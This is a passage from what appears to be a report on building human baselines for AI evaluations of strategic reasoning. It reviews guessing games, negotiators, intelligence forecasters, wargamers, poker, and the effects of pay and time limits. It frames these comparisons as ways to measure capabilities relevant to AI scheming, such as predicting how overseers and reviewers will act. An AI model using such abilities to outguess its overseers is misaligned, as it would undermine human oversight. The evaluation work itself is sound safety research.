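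Eleven students named 0 against the models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Six of them explained that they expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. Both expectations were wrong, as each model named 50. Naming 0 still wins in that case, because any guess below 50 beats two players who name 50.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Every student played against people first, so some may have worked out the game before they met the models. In one of the four sessions, the version against people was also the first game the students played. Without that session, the difference in averages shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rises, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but the increase narrowly misses the usual cutoff for significance. Earlier work by Agranov and colleagues,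 which Barak and Costa-Gomes cite, found a similar pattern, with people naming lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

Players' beliefs about their opponents are therefore a test condition, like pay and time. A human baseline for the guessing game should record who the players thought they were playing against, and the AI should get the same description of its opponents. If the human players expect other people and the AI's prompt mentions other AIs, the two scores aren't comparable.

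A tester who wants to measure reasoning alone can try to hold fixed what players believe about their opponents. *Measuring higher-order rationality with belief control* starts from the same problem, that choices alone don't reveal how well a player can reason. One solution is to tell people that they are playing against computers that follow the equilibrium. A person who still departs from the equilibrium has probably not worked it out.

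Barak and Costa-Gomes used a simpler check. They showed 72 students eight opponents' numbers and asked for the best reply, and 59 got it right. But only 16 of the students named 0 in at least one of two different two-player games. Most students could therefore do the arithmetic once they knew the other guesses, but found it much harder to analyze the game without them.

A test that tells players what to expect from their opponents measures reasoning better, but it doesn't measure how well they predict what real reviewers will do, which scheming requires. It would not identify a model that reasons perfectly but misjudges people, or one that reasons only a little but judges people well.

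### Language models and people in the same games

Language models' guesses have changed quickly. When Barak and Costa-Gomes prompted ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 in February 2024, both guessed 50, the level-0 average. A year later, Trencsenyi and colleagues tested newer models on the two-player game and reworded its description so that the models couldn't just match it to their training data.

| Player | Average guess | Depth by the level-k formula | Share who named 0 |
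|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.6 | 0.8 | about 10% |
| Professionals | 27.7 | 1.5 | about 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.3 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.9 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 2.9 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.7 | 0% |

GPT-4o's average guess was far better than the professionals', but all four models found the dominant choice, 0, less often than first-year students did. A guess of 11 beats most people but loses to every professional who named 0. The share of players choosing 0 is the more appropriate measure in a two-player game, because a player who understands the game has no reason to choose 11 over 0. The prompt also affected the results. GPT-4o's average guess was 14 when its instructions described it as a first-year student and 10.5 when they described it as a professor of game theory.

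A broader comparison uses *two-by-two games*, in which two players each choose between two actions. If each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4 points without ties, there are 144 different games, counting each player's position separately. They include the prisoner's dilemma and many games that researchers rarely study. In *Understanding Human Behavior via Similarity*, Camilo Moore, Germano and Nagel (2026) had 450 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom play all 144 games without feedback. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) then gave the same games to four models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.1, two versions of Qwen2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Only GPT-OSS wrote out its reasoning before answering.

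Thinking ahead in these games means considering the other player's points. For example, Left might give a player 2 points if the opponent chooses Top and 4 if the opponent chooses Bottom, while Right gives 3 or 1, respectively. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is equally likely to choose Top or Bottom. Left is then worth 3 points on average and Right is worth 2, so this player chooses Left. A level-2 player first checks the opponent's points. If Top gives the opponent more whatever the player does, the level-2 player expects Top and chooses Right, which gives 3 points instead of 2.

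Ferraz and colleagues estimated the reasoning level that best fits each player's choices, on a scale from 0 to 3. The crowdworkers, Llama and both versions of Qwen were all close to level 1, and GPT-OSS was at 2.07. As the games became more complex, choices became less consistent with game theory, at nearly the same rate for people as for the three weaker models. GPT-OSS declined much less.

Neither the people nor the models did well in the 18 games with two equilibria, where the players have to settle on the same one without communicating. The crowdworkers' choices would have led to an equilibrium 47% to 53% of the time, those of GPT-OSS 44% to 56%, and those of the other models only 17% to 33%. Players flipping coins would succeed half the time, since two of the four outcomes are equilibria. The weaker models probably did worse than chance because a level-1 player picks whichever action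 looks best for itself, and in some of these games no equilibrium results when both players do that.

Scores on these games also depend on what the tester counts as a correct choice. Ferraz and colleagues use a "canonical" action for each game, which is the dominant action if one exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, the canonical action is to defect, because defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does. But about 30% of the crowdworkers cooperated. Camilo Moore and colleagues found that people who otherwise follow level-k reasoning often switch to a fair and efficient outcome when the two conflict. Someone who cooperates for this reason lowers the human baseline, even though they may fully understand the game.

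People and models with similar scores may still reason differently. Ferraz and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes predicted which action the model's own points favored, but did no better than chance at predicting which action the opponent's points favored. This fits the level-1 behavior of the three weaker models, though a simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

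The test conditions favored GPT-OSS. It could write up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) before each answer, while the median crowdworker decision took 4.5 seconds. The crowdworkers might well have reached a higher level with more thought. They were also not specialists, so the comparison doesn't show how GPT-OSS ranks against game theorists. All four models date from 2024 or 2025 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. GPT-OSS reasoned about one level deeper than the hurried crowdworkers, and current models would probably reason deeper still in these games.

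## Do negotiators, intelligence officers and other adversarial professionals do better?

Whether adversarial professionals do better than other people depends on the test. They seem a natural comparison group for an AI that might scheme, because their job is to outthink opponents. Elite wargamers plan far better than novices, and senior policymakers reason further ahead than students in the guessing game. But in one experiment, American intelligence officers chose less consistently than college students. Recent poker studies compare language models mainly with computer programs rather than with people.

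### Negotiators and policymakers

Professional negotiators know the goods and prices in their own field, so if they beat amateurs there, the reason could be that knowledge rather than bargaining skill. A task that is new to everyone helps separate the two. Neale and Northcraft (1986) used a novel task to compare expert and amateur negotiators in *Experts, amateurs, and refrigerators*.

Experience improves some negotiating skills more than others. In *The influence of experience on negotiation performance*, Thompson studied two skills that help both sides get a better deal: logrolling, or trading concessions across issues, and noticing when both sides want the same thing. In logrolling, a supplier who cares most about price and a customer who cares most about the delivery date can each give way on the issue that matters less to them. People who had learned to do this in one negotiation could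 apply it in different ones, but they were much less able to notice shared interests. A negotiation test made up of trade-offs would therefore probably favor experienced people more than a test with hidden shared interests.

The most detailed evidence on senior policymakers comes from *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014), which compared 102 members of the American policy and business elite with 132 college students. The elite group had an average of 21 years of experience. Sixty-seven had held high-level government jobs, some as members of the House of Representatives; 27 were senior corporate strategists; and eight came from think tanks and nongovernmental organizations.

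Both groups played an *ultimatum game* over a $100 lottery prize. One player offers a share, and the other states the smallest share they would accept. If the offer is at least that high, they split the prize as offered. Otherwise, both get nothing. The players decide at the same time, so the second player's demand can't influence the offer and can only block a deal. Someone who wants only money should therefore demand almost nothing.

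In the ultimatum game, the elites demanded $31 on average and the students $25, so the elites were further from self-interested play. They also offered slightly more, $43 compared with $39. But the elites did better in six versions of the guessing game, each with a different multiplier. They were 29 percentage points less likely than students to guess at random, 20 points more likely to reason at level 1, and 9 points more likely to reach level 2 or above. If the scoring rule rewards self-interested play, a threshold based on these elites would be higher than one based on the students in the guessing game and lower in the ultimatum game.

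Experience is a more likely explanation for the elites' high demands than weak reasoning. Elites with more years in their field demanded more, while demands didn't rise strongly with age in a separate sample of 1,007 crowdworkers. LeVeck and colleagues can't tell whether people learn to bargain this way or people who already do get promoted. Weak reasoning doesn't explain the high demands, because within both groups the people who reasoned further ahead demanded less.

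The elites also knew they were playing other elites, while the students knew they were playing other students. That difference could account for the higher offers, since a proposer who expects a high demand should offer more. But someone who wants only money has no reason to make a high demand, whoever the opponent is. A $100 prize may mean little to a former member of Congress, but the researchers found no effect of self-reported income.

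### Intelligence officers and the wording of a choice

Intelligence officers did worse than students in an experiment on *framing*, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave 30 problems to staff of an American intelligence agency, college students and older adults. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another version offers 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. Both versions describe the same options, and an average of 200 people survive under each option.

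The wording affected the agents' choices more than the students', and the agents were more confident. The adults, chosen to resemble the students, were in between. Reyna and colleagues attribute this to expertise. Experienced people rely more on the gist of a situation, and "some people will certainly die" has a different gist from "some people will certainly be saved". An experimental manipulation also made the students show as much bias as the agents, so a change in test conditions can matter as much as a change of population.

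The sample was small, with 36 intelligence staff, 63 students and 54 adults, and 16% of the intelligence staff were administrators rather than agents (Jarrett, 2013, *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*). The problems also have no opponent, so they don't test strategic reasoning. The results do show that an adversarial job doesn't guarantee consistent judgment.

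### Intelligence forecasts

Forecasting is closer to intelligence analysts' actual work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made over about six years. The analysts did well on discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. They also did well on calibration, which means that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Their remaining errors came mostly from underconfidence.

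By contrast, political experts who in 1988 made forecasts up to five years ahead often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance, according to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015). But Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worry that the Canadian analysts and other forecasters may not be comparable. A forecaster asked whether a stable government will survive the month will score better than an equally skilled one asked about a coup five years away.

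Amateurs who answer the same questions as analysts make a better comparison. News reports have overstated the evidence that "superforecasters", the best amateurs in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government, beat analysts with classified information by about 30%. Oliver, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the underlying study, by Goldstein and colleagues, covered 139 questions and used forecasts from a much broader group of volunteers, not just superforecasters. It also used a statistical formula to combine the amateurs' forecasts, while the analysts traded in a *prediction market*, where people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast. Such formulas tend to be more accurate than markets, so some of the amateurs' lead may come from the method.

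A dispute about this kind of market shows how hard it is to score analysts fairly. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared forecasts from a market open only to US intelligence analysts with those in ordinary intelligence reports. The reports seldom state probabilities, so five other analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market was more accurate. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, Mandel (2019) reanalyzed the data using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

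| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Five analysts' own forecasts, before reading the reports | 0.194 |
| Five analysts' estimates of what the reports implied | 0.252 |
| Five analysts' own forecasts, after reading the reports | 0.150 |

Working alone, the five analysts matched the market's accuracy. Their estimates of what the reports implied also followed their own opinions. Across the five analysts, the accuracy of these estimates and the accuracy of their own forecasts had a correlation of 0.98. Mandel concludes that the study effectively compared the market with the five analysts rather than with the reports.

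The five analysts differed more from one another than the methods did. Their accuracy scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The worst analyst made 33 forecasts and the best made 75, so luck and harder questions may explain part of the range. Still, a baseline based on one of these analysts could be very different from a baseline based on another, even though all five have the same profession.

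### Wargames

Skilled people show the clearest advantage in a wargame. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested about 150 people from professional colleges and universities on scenarios from a large online wargaming platform. The participants fell into three tiers. The lowest were entry-level strategists who knew some basic game theory but had little practice, the middle tier were experienced players, and the elite tier included national-level competitors and instructors in military strategy.

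| Group | Planning | Understanding the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 92.3 | 85.5 |
| Experienced | 80.7 | 85.7 |
| Entry-level | 45.0 | 77.9 |
| Best language model tested | 60.0 (GPT-4.1) | 49.1 (DeepSeek R1) |

The models are several generations old, so their scores are out of date. At the time, GPT-4.1 would have scored 15 points above a planning threshold based on the average entry-level strategist, but almost 21 points below one based on experienced players.

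Skill made much less difference to understanding opponents. In this part of the test, people inferred an opponent's attitude to risk and preference for quick or long-term gains from the opponent's moves, and predicted the next move of an opponent whose preferences they already knew. Entry-level strategists were about as good as the elite at recognizing a cautious opponent (84.1 and 84.2), but about 15 points worse at inferring whether an opponent preferred quick or long-term gains. For scheming, predicting a particular overseer probably matters more than drawing up a good battle plan. A threshold for that ability would be only about 8 points higher if it were based on the elite instead of entry-level strategists.

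There are also two reasons to be cautious about the planning gap. First, a language model graded the plans on criteria that included logic, clarity and respect for the principles of the game, so people who know how strategists write could gain points without planning any better. Second, the elite tier included people who had already succeeded in wargame competitions, so their high scores don't show that a military career would produce the same skill.

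In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited a larger group, 214 national security experts with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government and academia. The experts worked in 48 teams as advisers to the US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then chose a response after it misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia.

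The researchers designed the game to have no best action, so it can't show who plays better. They compared how often experts and language models chose each of 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequencies on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The least capable of the three models resembled the experts most, which is a good reason not to treat similarity to professionals as a measure of ability. The comparison also doesn't show whether 48 teams of laypeople would have chosen differently from the experts.

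The use of teams also complicates the comparison. Each team made a single set of decisions after a discussion, so its choices could reflect its most persuasive member more than its average one. When Lamparth and colleagues had a language model simulate the discussion, the simulated players hardly disagreed. The model's choices didn't change significantly even when its instructions described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Testing an AI that answers alone is different from testing one that simulates a committee, and neither is quite the same as testing a team of people.

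### Poker

Poker professionals have an advantage as a comparison group because their winnings and losses provide a record of their skill. Recent work on language models makes little use of that record. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, had models play two forms of poker against four conventional game-playing programs. They also had GPT-4.1-mini grade the models' written reasoning from 0 to 2 on its use of game theory, its factual accuracy and its consistency with the action chosen. In limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, the best model, o4-mini, averaged 1.70, while the "professional" reference scored 2.

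That reference consists of 20 examples of professional-style reasoning that Dai and colleagues prepared with GPT-5. It doesn't come from professionals' play, so it is not a human baseline, and the difference between 1.70 and 2 doesn't measure how far o4-mini was from any actual player.

In *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), experienced high-stakes players wrote detailed rules covering about 60 betting situations and 23 kinds of hand. A program showed the language model only the rules relevant to each decision. The models played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard, a program that plays close to the game's equilibrium. The table gives the models' average losses per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets).

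| Model | Loss without the rules | Loss with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 | 87 |

Slumbot, a strong older poker program, lost 194 to the same opponent. The rules cut the models' losses by roughly half or more, so the players' knowledge clearly helped a lot. But Li and colleagues base the phrase "expert-level" in their title on comparisons with programs, and the losses don't show where a professional would rank.

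Newer models need less help, at least in smaller games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, play each other in newly generated two-player betting games that they could not have memorized. In 27 games with a known exact solution, the leading models earned as much as an equilibrium player would, while weaker models lost to the equilibrium strategy.

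Even a perfect result against an equilibrium player doesn't show that a model could compete with a professional. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random. Someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against that strategy, but loses every round to an opponent who notices the habit. Good poker players look for such habits. The list of professional considerations that Dai and colleagues took from a player's blog includes physical tells, the opponent's history and the mistakes worth exploiting. An equilibrium program isn't designed to exploit mistakes and makes few of its own, so a match against it barely tests these skills.

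*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) describes matches between people and programs as costly, hard to organize and feasible only for well-funded research. Luck is a large part of the problem, because it takes many hands to measure a difference in skill precisely. GTO Wizard's advantage over Slumbot still had a margin of error of 41 after 150,000 hands, which would take a person 750 hours to play at 200 hands an hour. Statistical methods that remove some of the luck reduce the number of hands needed, but a baseline with dozens of professionals would still take a long time.

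### How to identify a skilled professional

Testers could select adversarial professionals by job title, years of service or measured results. Job title is the easiest to check and probably the least informative. Selecting by title would not distinguish Mandel's best analysts from the worst, and a criterion of "intelligence staff" would include the administrators in the intelligence agency sample.

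Longer service does not consistently go with better performance. According to a Policy Options account of the forecasting study, senior Canadian analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. But in the ultimatum game, more experienced elites deviated more from self-interested play. Long experience seems to make people better at the tasks their job rewards, and it can make them look worse on a test that rewards something else.

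Measured past performance is the best-supported predictor of skill. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* reports on a two-year tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Forecasters' skill was surprisingly consistent over time, so a good record predicted good forecasts later. Cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability and working in a team also predicted accuracy.

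If a tester selects people by their scores and uses the same scores as the baseline, the baseline will be too high, because the top scorers on any test are partly lucky. Suppose that scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.6, and that the tester picks people who averaged two standard deviations above the mean on the first. Their expected average on the second is only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The tester should therefore select people with one set of questions and take the baseline from another. Otherwise, an AI that matches these people's real ability will seem to fall short.

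It is difficult to select the best forecasters from an intelligence agency that doesn't score its forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, write that the US intelligence community does not systematically assess the accuracy of its estimates. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many people in that community resisted rigorous measurement and were more comfortable with critical review.

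Researchers usually have to accept whoever volunteers. The staff in the framing experiment were volunteers from an agency the researchers did not name, mostly special agents with an average of seven years there, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Spooky Judgments*. Outsiders can't tell whether these volunteers were typical of their agency, and another team can't knowingly recruit from it. Volunteers may also be unusually good at the task. Mandel notes that analysts who chose to join the prediction market may have been those who like making numerical forecasts and are better at it.

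With only 36 people, the standard error of a percentage can be as high as 8.3 points, compared with 3.5 for a sample of 200. Larger samples of prominent people are possible, though. *How Do Politicians Bargain?* reports on an ultimatum game with 1,100 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Unlike politicians, intelligence officers are often not publicly known and are hard for researchers to contact.

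### What laboratory tasks leave out

Professionals could fairly object that these tests omit most of what they are good at. A negotiator normally prepares for weeks, knows the other side's history and will meet the same people again. An interrogator can check a story against records and return with new questions. The ultimatum game allows none of this because it pairs anonymous strangers for a single decision.

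In UC Merced's *Study: Real-World Negotiators Bargain More Fairly*, LeVeck explains the elites' results by arguing that people in high-level negotiations learn over their careers that they benefit from making fair offers and rejecting low ones. Someone known to refuse bad deals will get better offers in the future. The habit costs money in a game played only once, but it could be an excellent strategy over a career. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making* reports that Reyna takes a similar view of intelligence officers. She thinks experience can improve performance in some cases but also cause predictable errors.

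This objection is convincing for the ultimatum game and the framing problems, which are unlike most of what these people do at work. It is much weaker for forecasts about world events, which are part of an analyst's job. The objection also explains only why a test might miss an advantage. Showing that the advantage exists would require a test with repeated meetings, time to prepare and opponents who have something to hide, in which professionals do better than other people under the same conditions.

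Scoring the work professionals already do, as Mandel and Barnes did with real intelligence forecasts, avoids artificial tasks. But the questions then differ from those that other people or an AI would answer, which is the problem Tetlock and Mellers raise. Researchers could avoid this by giving an AI and a group of amateurs the analysts' new questions on the day the analysts receive them, with the same background material. The agency would have to share its questions and possibly classified information, and let outsiders see how its analysts scored.

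## How much do pay and time limits change human scores?

Pay and time limits can each change human scores a lot or hardly at all. In one experiment, Israeli students averaged 23 correct answers out of 50 at one rate of pay and 35 at another. In a second experiment, Kenyan students could earn a bonus of more than a month's income and still did little better on most problems. These results fit together if pay mainly changes how hard people try. Higher pay would then mostly help people who could solve the problems but weren't making the effort, rather than those who were trying but didn't see how.

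### What does each kind of payment reward?

Under a *flat fee*, everyone who finishes gets the same amount. A crowdworker paid $1 to play the guessing game earns it whether they name 50 after ten seconds or think for five minutes, but thinking for five minutes lowers the hourly rate to $12. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann treat thinking time as a choice in which people trade speed against performance, depending on the size of the reward and what else they could do with the time.

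Paying people per correct answer gives them a reason to think, but the tester first has to define a correct answer. In a large game where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, paying for numbers near 0 rewards knowing the equilibrium, while paying for numbers near two thirds of the actual average rewards predicting the other players.

A *prize for winning* also rewards prediction, but it motivates people less as the group grows. Suppose the prize is $20 and careful thought doubles a player's chance of winning. With ten players, the chance rises from 10% to 20%, so the thought is worth $2. With 1,000 players, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, so it is worth 2 cents. In theory, prizes for only the top few also encourage people to take risks, though *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) noted that researchers had not tested this carefully.

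*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies from before December 2023 in which crowdworkers made decisions with an AI's help. Of these, 47 reported both a base payment and a bonus, 36 only a base payment and 5 only a bonus. Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb, without explaining them, and only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results. Studies that collect human baselines for AI tests often use the same crowdwork platforms and probably have similar gaps in their reporting.

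How people earn a bonus can matter as much as its size. One study in the review paid $1 for completing the task and another $5 to anyone whose accuracy exceeded 65%. Someone confident of getting 75% right has no financial reason to aim for 90%, and someone who expects to get 40% right may see no point in trying. A tester who wants to know how well people can do should probably pay for each correct answer.

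### Small payments and the decision to try

The best-known evidence that a small payment can produce lower scores than no payment comes from an experiment in Israel. In *Pay Enough* (a 1998 working paper, published in a journal in 2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university admissions test. They chose questions that depended mostly on reasoning and computation, so that effort would affect scores. Every student received 60 shekels for coming (about $17 at the exchange rate in Rydval and Ortmann's *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*), and three of the four groups also earned money for each correct answer.

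| Pay per correct answer | Average score | Students scoring below 16 | Average without those students | Average of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 of 40 | 33.1 | 43.0 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 cents) | 23.1 | 11 of 40 | 30.7 | 40.1 |
| 1 shekel (about 29 cents) | 34.7 | 0 of 40 | 34.7 | 45.5 |
| 3 shekels (about 86 cents) | 34.1 | 0 of 40 | 34.1 | 45.0 |

A threshold set at the average student's score would be 50% higher if students were paid 1 shekel per answer than if they were paid a tenth of a shekel. Raising the pay from 1 shekel to 3 made no difference.

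Most of the variation comes from students who hardly tried. Eight of the 40 students on the lowest pay rate got no answers right, as did four of those without performance pay. Among students who got at least 16 answers right, the pay groups' averages differ by only 4 points. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that any offer of money leads people to see the task as a paid job and then judge whether the pay is worth the effort. Rydval and Ortmann add that a tiny payment may feel like an insult.

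The harm from small payments is less certain than the benefit of larger ones. The gap between the unpaid students and those on the lowest rate has a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 cutoff. But the researchers found a similar drop among high-school students collecting for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 for pairs paid 1% of what they collected and 219 for pairs paid 10%.

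People who set pay don't seem to expect small payments to lower scores. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer a test-taker gave. Each could pay the test-taker a tenth of a shekel per correct answer or nothing, and 46 chose to pay. A researcher who adds a token bonus to a crowdwork task could be making the same mistake.

Rydval and Ortmann reanalyzed the individual scores and found that pay mattered less than who took the test. The median scores of any two pay groups differed by at most 13 answers. Among students who earned 1 or 3 shekels per answer, the best got 50 right and the worst 16, a gap of 34. They attribute this gap to ability, but their only measure of ability is the same test, so luck and effort may explain some of it. Effort probably doesn't explain most of it, because nobody in these two groups seems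 to have given up.

### Why very large payments often do little

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that compared different levels of performance pay. The most common result was no change in average performance. When performance did change, it was usually because a study introduced some payment for performance, while increasing an existing payment more often had no effect. They chose the studies partly because they happened to know them, and they invite readers to treat the review as an informed essay.

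Camerer and Hogarth (1999) use an analogy to production to explain why pay has mixed effects on performance. A person's effort is labor, and their know-how, such as a useful rule or method, is capital. More pay can increase effort within minutes, but it usually can't produce know-how during an experiment that lasts an hour or two. Pay should therefore help when a task mostly needs effort, and do little when people can already do it easily or lack the method they need.

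One study tested people's memory for a list of 28 internal controls that accountants might look for when auditing a firm. People who earned money for each correct item worked about three minutes longer than people on a flat fee. They recalled 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group, but the gap was smaller when people only had to recognize the items on a new list (16.3 compared with 15.8). Extra time helps more with recall because people can retrieve more items by searching their memory for longer, whereas an item on a list rarely becomes more familiar when they keep looking at it.

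More effort can even slow people down. In two studies of puzzles that people solve by abandoning the obvious approach, participants working for money took longer to find the solution. They may have worked harder at the approach they needed to give up.

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether very large bonuses change scores on problems that people often get wrong. The 1,236 participants, all students in Nairobi, were offered either a standard bonus of $1.30 or one of $130 for a correct answer.

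Two of the problems came from the *Cognitive Reflection Test*, in which a wrong answer quickly comes to mind. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. The *base-rate* problems asked, for instance, how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer. People tend to forget that the disease is rare. In the *card selection* problems, students chose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds.

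| Problem | Correct with the standard bonus | Change with the large bonus | Extra time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +9.9 points | 35% |
| Base rates, as counts of people with a diagram | 25% | +7.5 points | 52% |
| Base rates, as probabilities | 11% | −2.7 points | 47% |
| Card selection, about a legal drinking age | 59% | +2.8 points | 28% |
| Card selection, about numbers and colors | 19% | −4.8 points | 30% |

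The students spent more time on every type of problem when the bonus was large, so they clearly took the money seriously. But only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. In a sixth task, an irrelevant number influenced students' estimates just as much when the bonus was large. The bonus may still have moderately improved scores on the more intuitive problems, since the data can't rule out a gain of up to 18 points on the base-rate problem with a diagram.

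Enke and colleagues think that effort helps people overrule a hasty answer but doesn't supply a missing idea. In the bat-and-ball problem, anyone who checks the answer of 10 shillings finds that the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120 instead of 110. Checking doesn't help with the mammogram problem unless the person knows how to combine the rarity of the disease with the accuracy of the test. Across all the problems, students who spent an extra minute were only about one percentage point more likely to be right.

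Doing well in the guessing game probably takes both effort and insight. Working out that 33 is a better guess than 50 takes a little effort, while seeing that the same argument continues all the way to 0 is closer to an insight. If so, better pay should reduce the number of random guesses more than it increases the number of players who find the equilibrium.

Evidence from games in general is less clear. Camerer and Hogarth report that higher pay rarely changed average behavior in games and bargaining. Enke and colleagues cite several studies, most of them published after Camerer and Hogarth's review, in which higher stakes often led more people to play the equilibrium. A tester can't assume either result for a new game, but a pilot study with two pay levels would be a cheap way to check whether pay matters.

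Pay can also shift a threshold without changing the average. Camerer and Hogarth found that higher pay often narrows the spread of answers, probably because fewer people answer thoughtlessly. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The 90th percentile is 50 + 1.28 × 20 = 75.6. If better pay halves the standard deviation, the 90th percentile falls to 62.8, so a threshold set there becomes easier for an AI to cross. Something like this could happen in the guessing game, where about one in ten random guesses is below 10 and the level-k formula counts those guesses as four or more steps of reasoning.

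### When is another step of reasoning worth it?

Alaoui and Penta, in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), model a player who decides after each step of reasoning whether to take another. Each step has a value, because it may lead to a better choice, and a mental cost. The player takes step k only if

value of step k ≥ cost of step k

and stops at the first step that fails this test. Suppose that the first three steps cost a player the equivalent of 20 cents, 50 cents and $2. If each step is worth $1, the player stops after two. If a larger prize makes each step worth $4, the player takes the third as well. For someone who has no idea how to continue, the cost of the next step is in effect infinite, and no prize is large enough. The model therefore allows for both the Israeli and the Kenyan results.

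In a game, the player's choice also depends on the opponents:

level played = the smaller of (own limit) and (opponents' expected level + 1)

Suppose a player expects everyone else to stop at level 1. A larger prize might raise the player's limit from four steps of reasoning to five, but the guess would stay at 22.2. An unchanged guess therefore doesn't prove that pay had no effect on reasoning.

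Alaoui and Penta tested the model with a version of the *money-request game*, which makes steps of reasoning easy to count. In the basic game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for one point less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 points. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player 18, and so on. As the model predicts, people asked for lower numbers when the bonus was larger and when they believed their opponents were more sophisticated.

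A time limit works in the opposite direction from pay. Each additional step uses up some of the limited time, and no further steps are possible once it runs out. One of the main ways pay affects scores is by changing how much time people spend. *The Importance of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation for Measuring IQ* (2013) models how much time people spend on each question separately from how much that time improves their answers. In its laboratory data, payment and enjoyable questions both led people to spend more time, which improved their performance.

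### Three minutes of the guessing game

*Naive play and the process of choice in guessing games* (Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman, 2015) tracked players' thinking second by second. Eight students had already played an ordinary guessing game. New participants won $10 if their guess was closer to two thirds of those students' average than the students' own guesses were. This setup would suit a comparison with an AI, because every person and every model would face the same opponents.

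In the main version, 60 participants had three minutes to choose a number and could change it at any time. A computer then picked a random second, and only the number selected at that moment counted. This gave participants a reason to enter their best guess immediately and update it whenever they thought of a better one. Separate groups had a single limit of 30 seconds or three minutes. Their final numbers were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main version at the same times, so the unusual payment rule doesn't seem to have changed how people played.

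Extra time helped some people much more than others. Agranov and colleagues classified 47% of players as naive because they chose a number above 64 after the first 40 seconds, and such a number can never do better than 64. The naive players' average choice was 53.2 in the first minute, 50.3 in the second and 51.0 in the third, about what random guessing would produce. The other players' numbers fell almost three times as fast over the three minutes. On average, they made their last change after 97 seconds, so a 30-second limit would have interrupted many of them.

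A longer time limit should therefore raise a threshold based on the best players more than one based on weaker players. A single final answer also supports few conclusions. Only about 10% of participants ended on a number above 64, although almost half had chosen such a number well into the game. Three players who ended on 33 had made very different choices before it.

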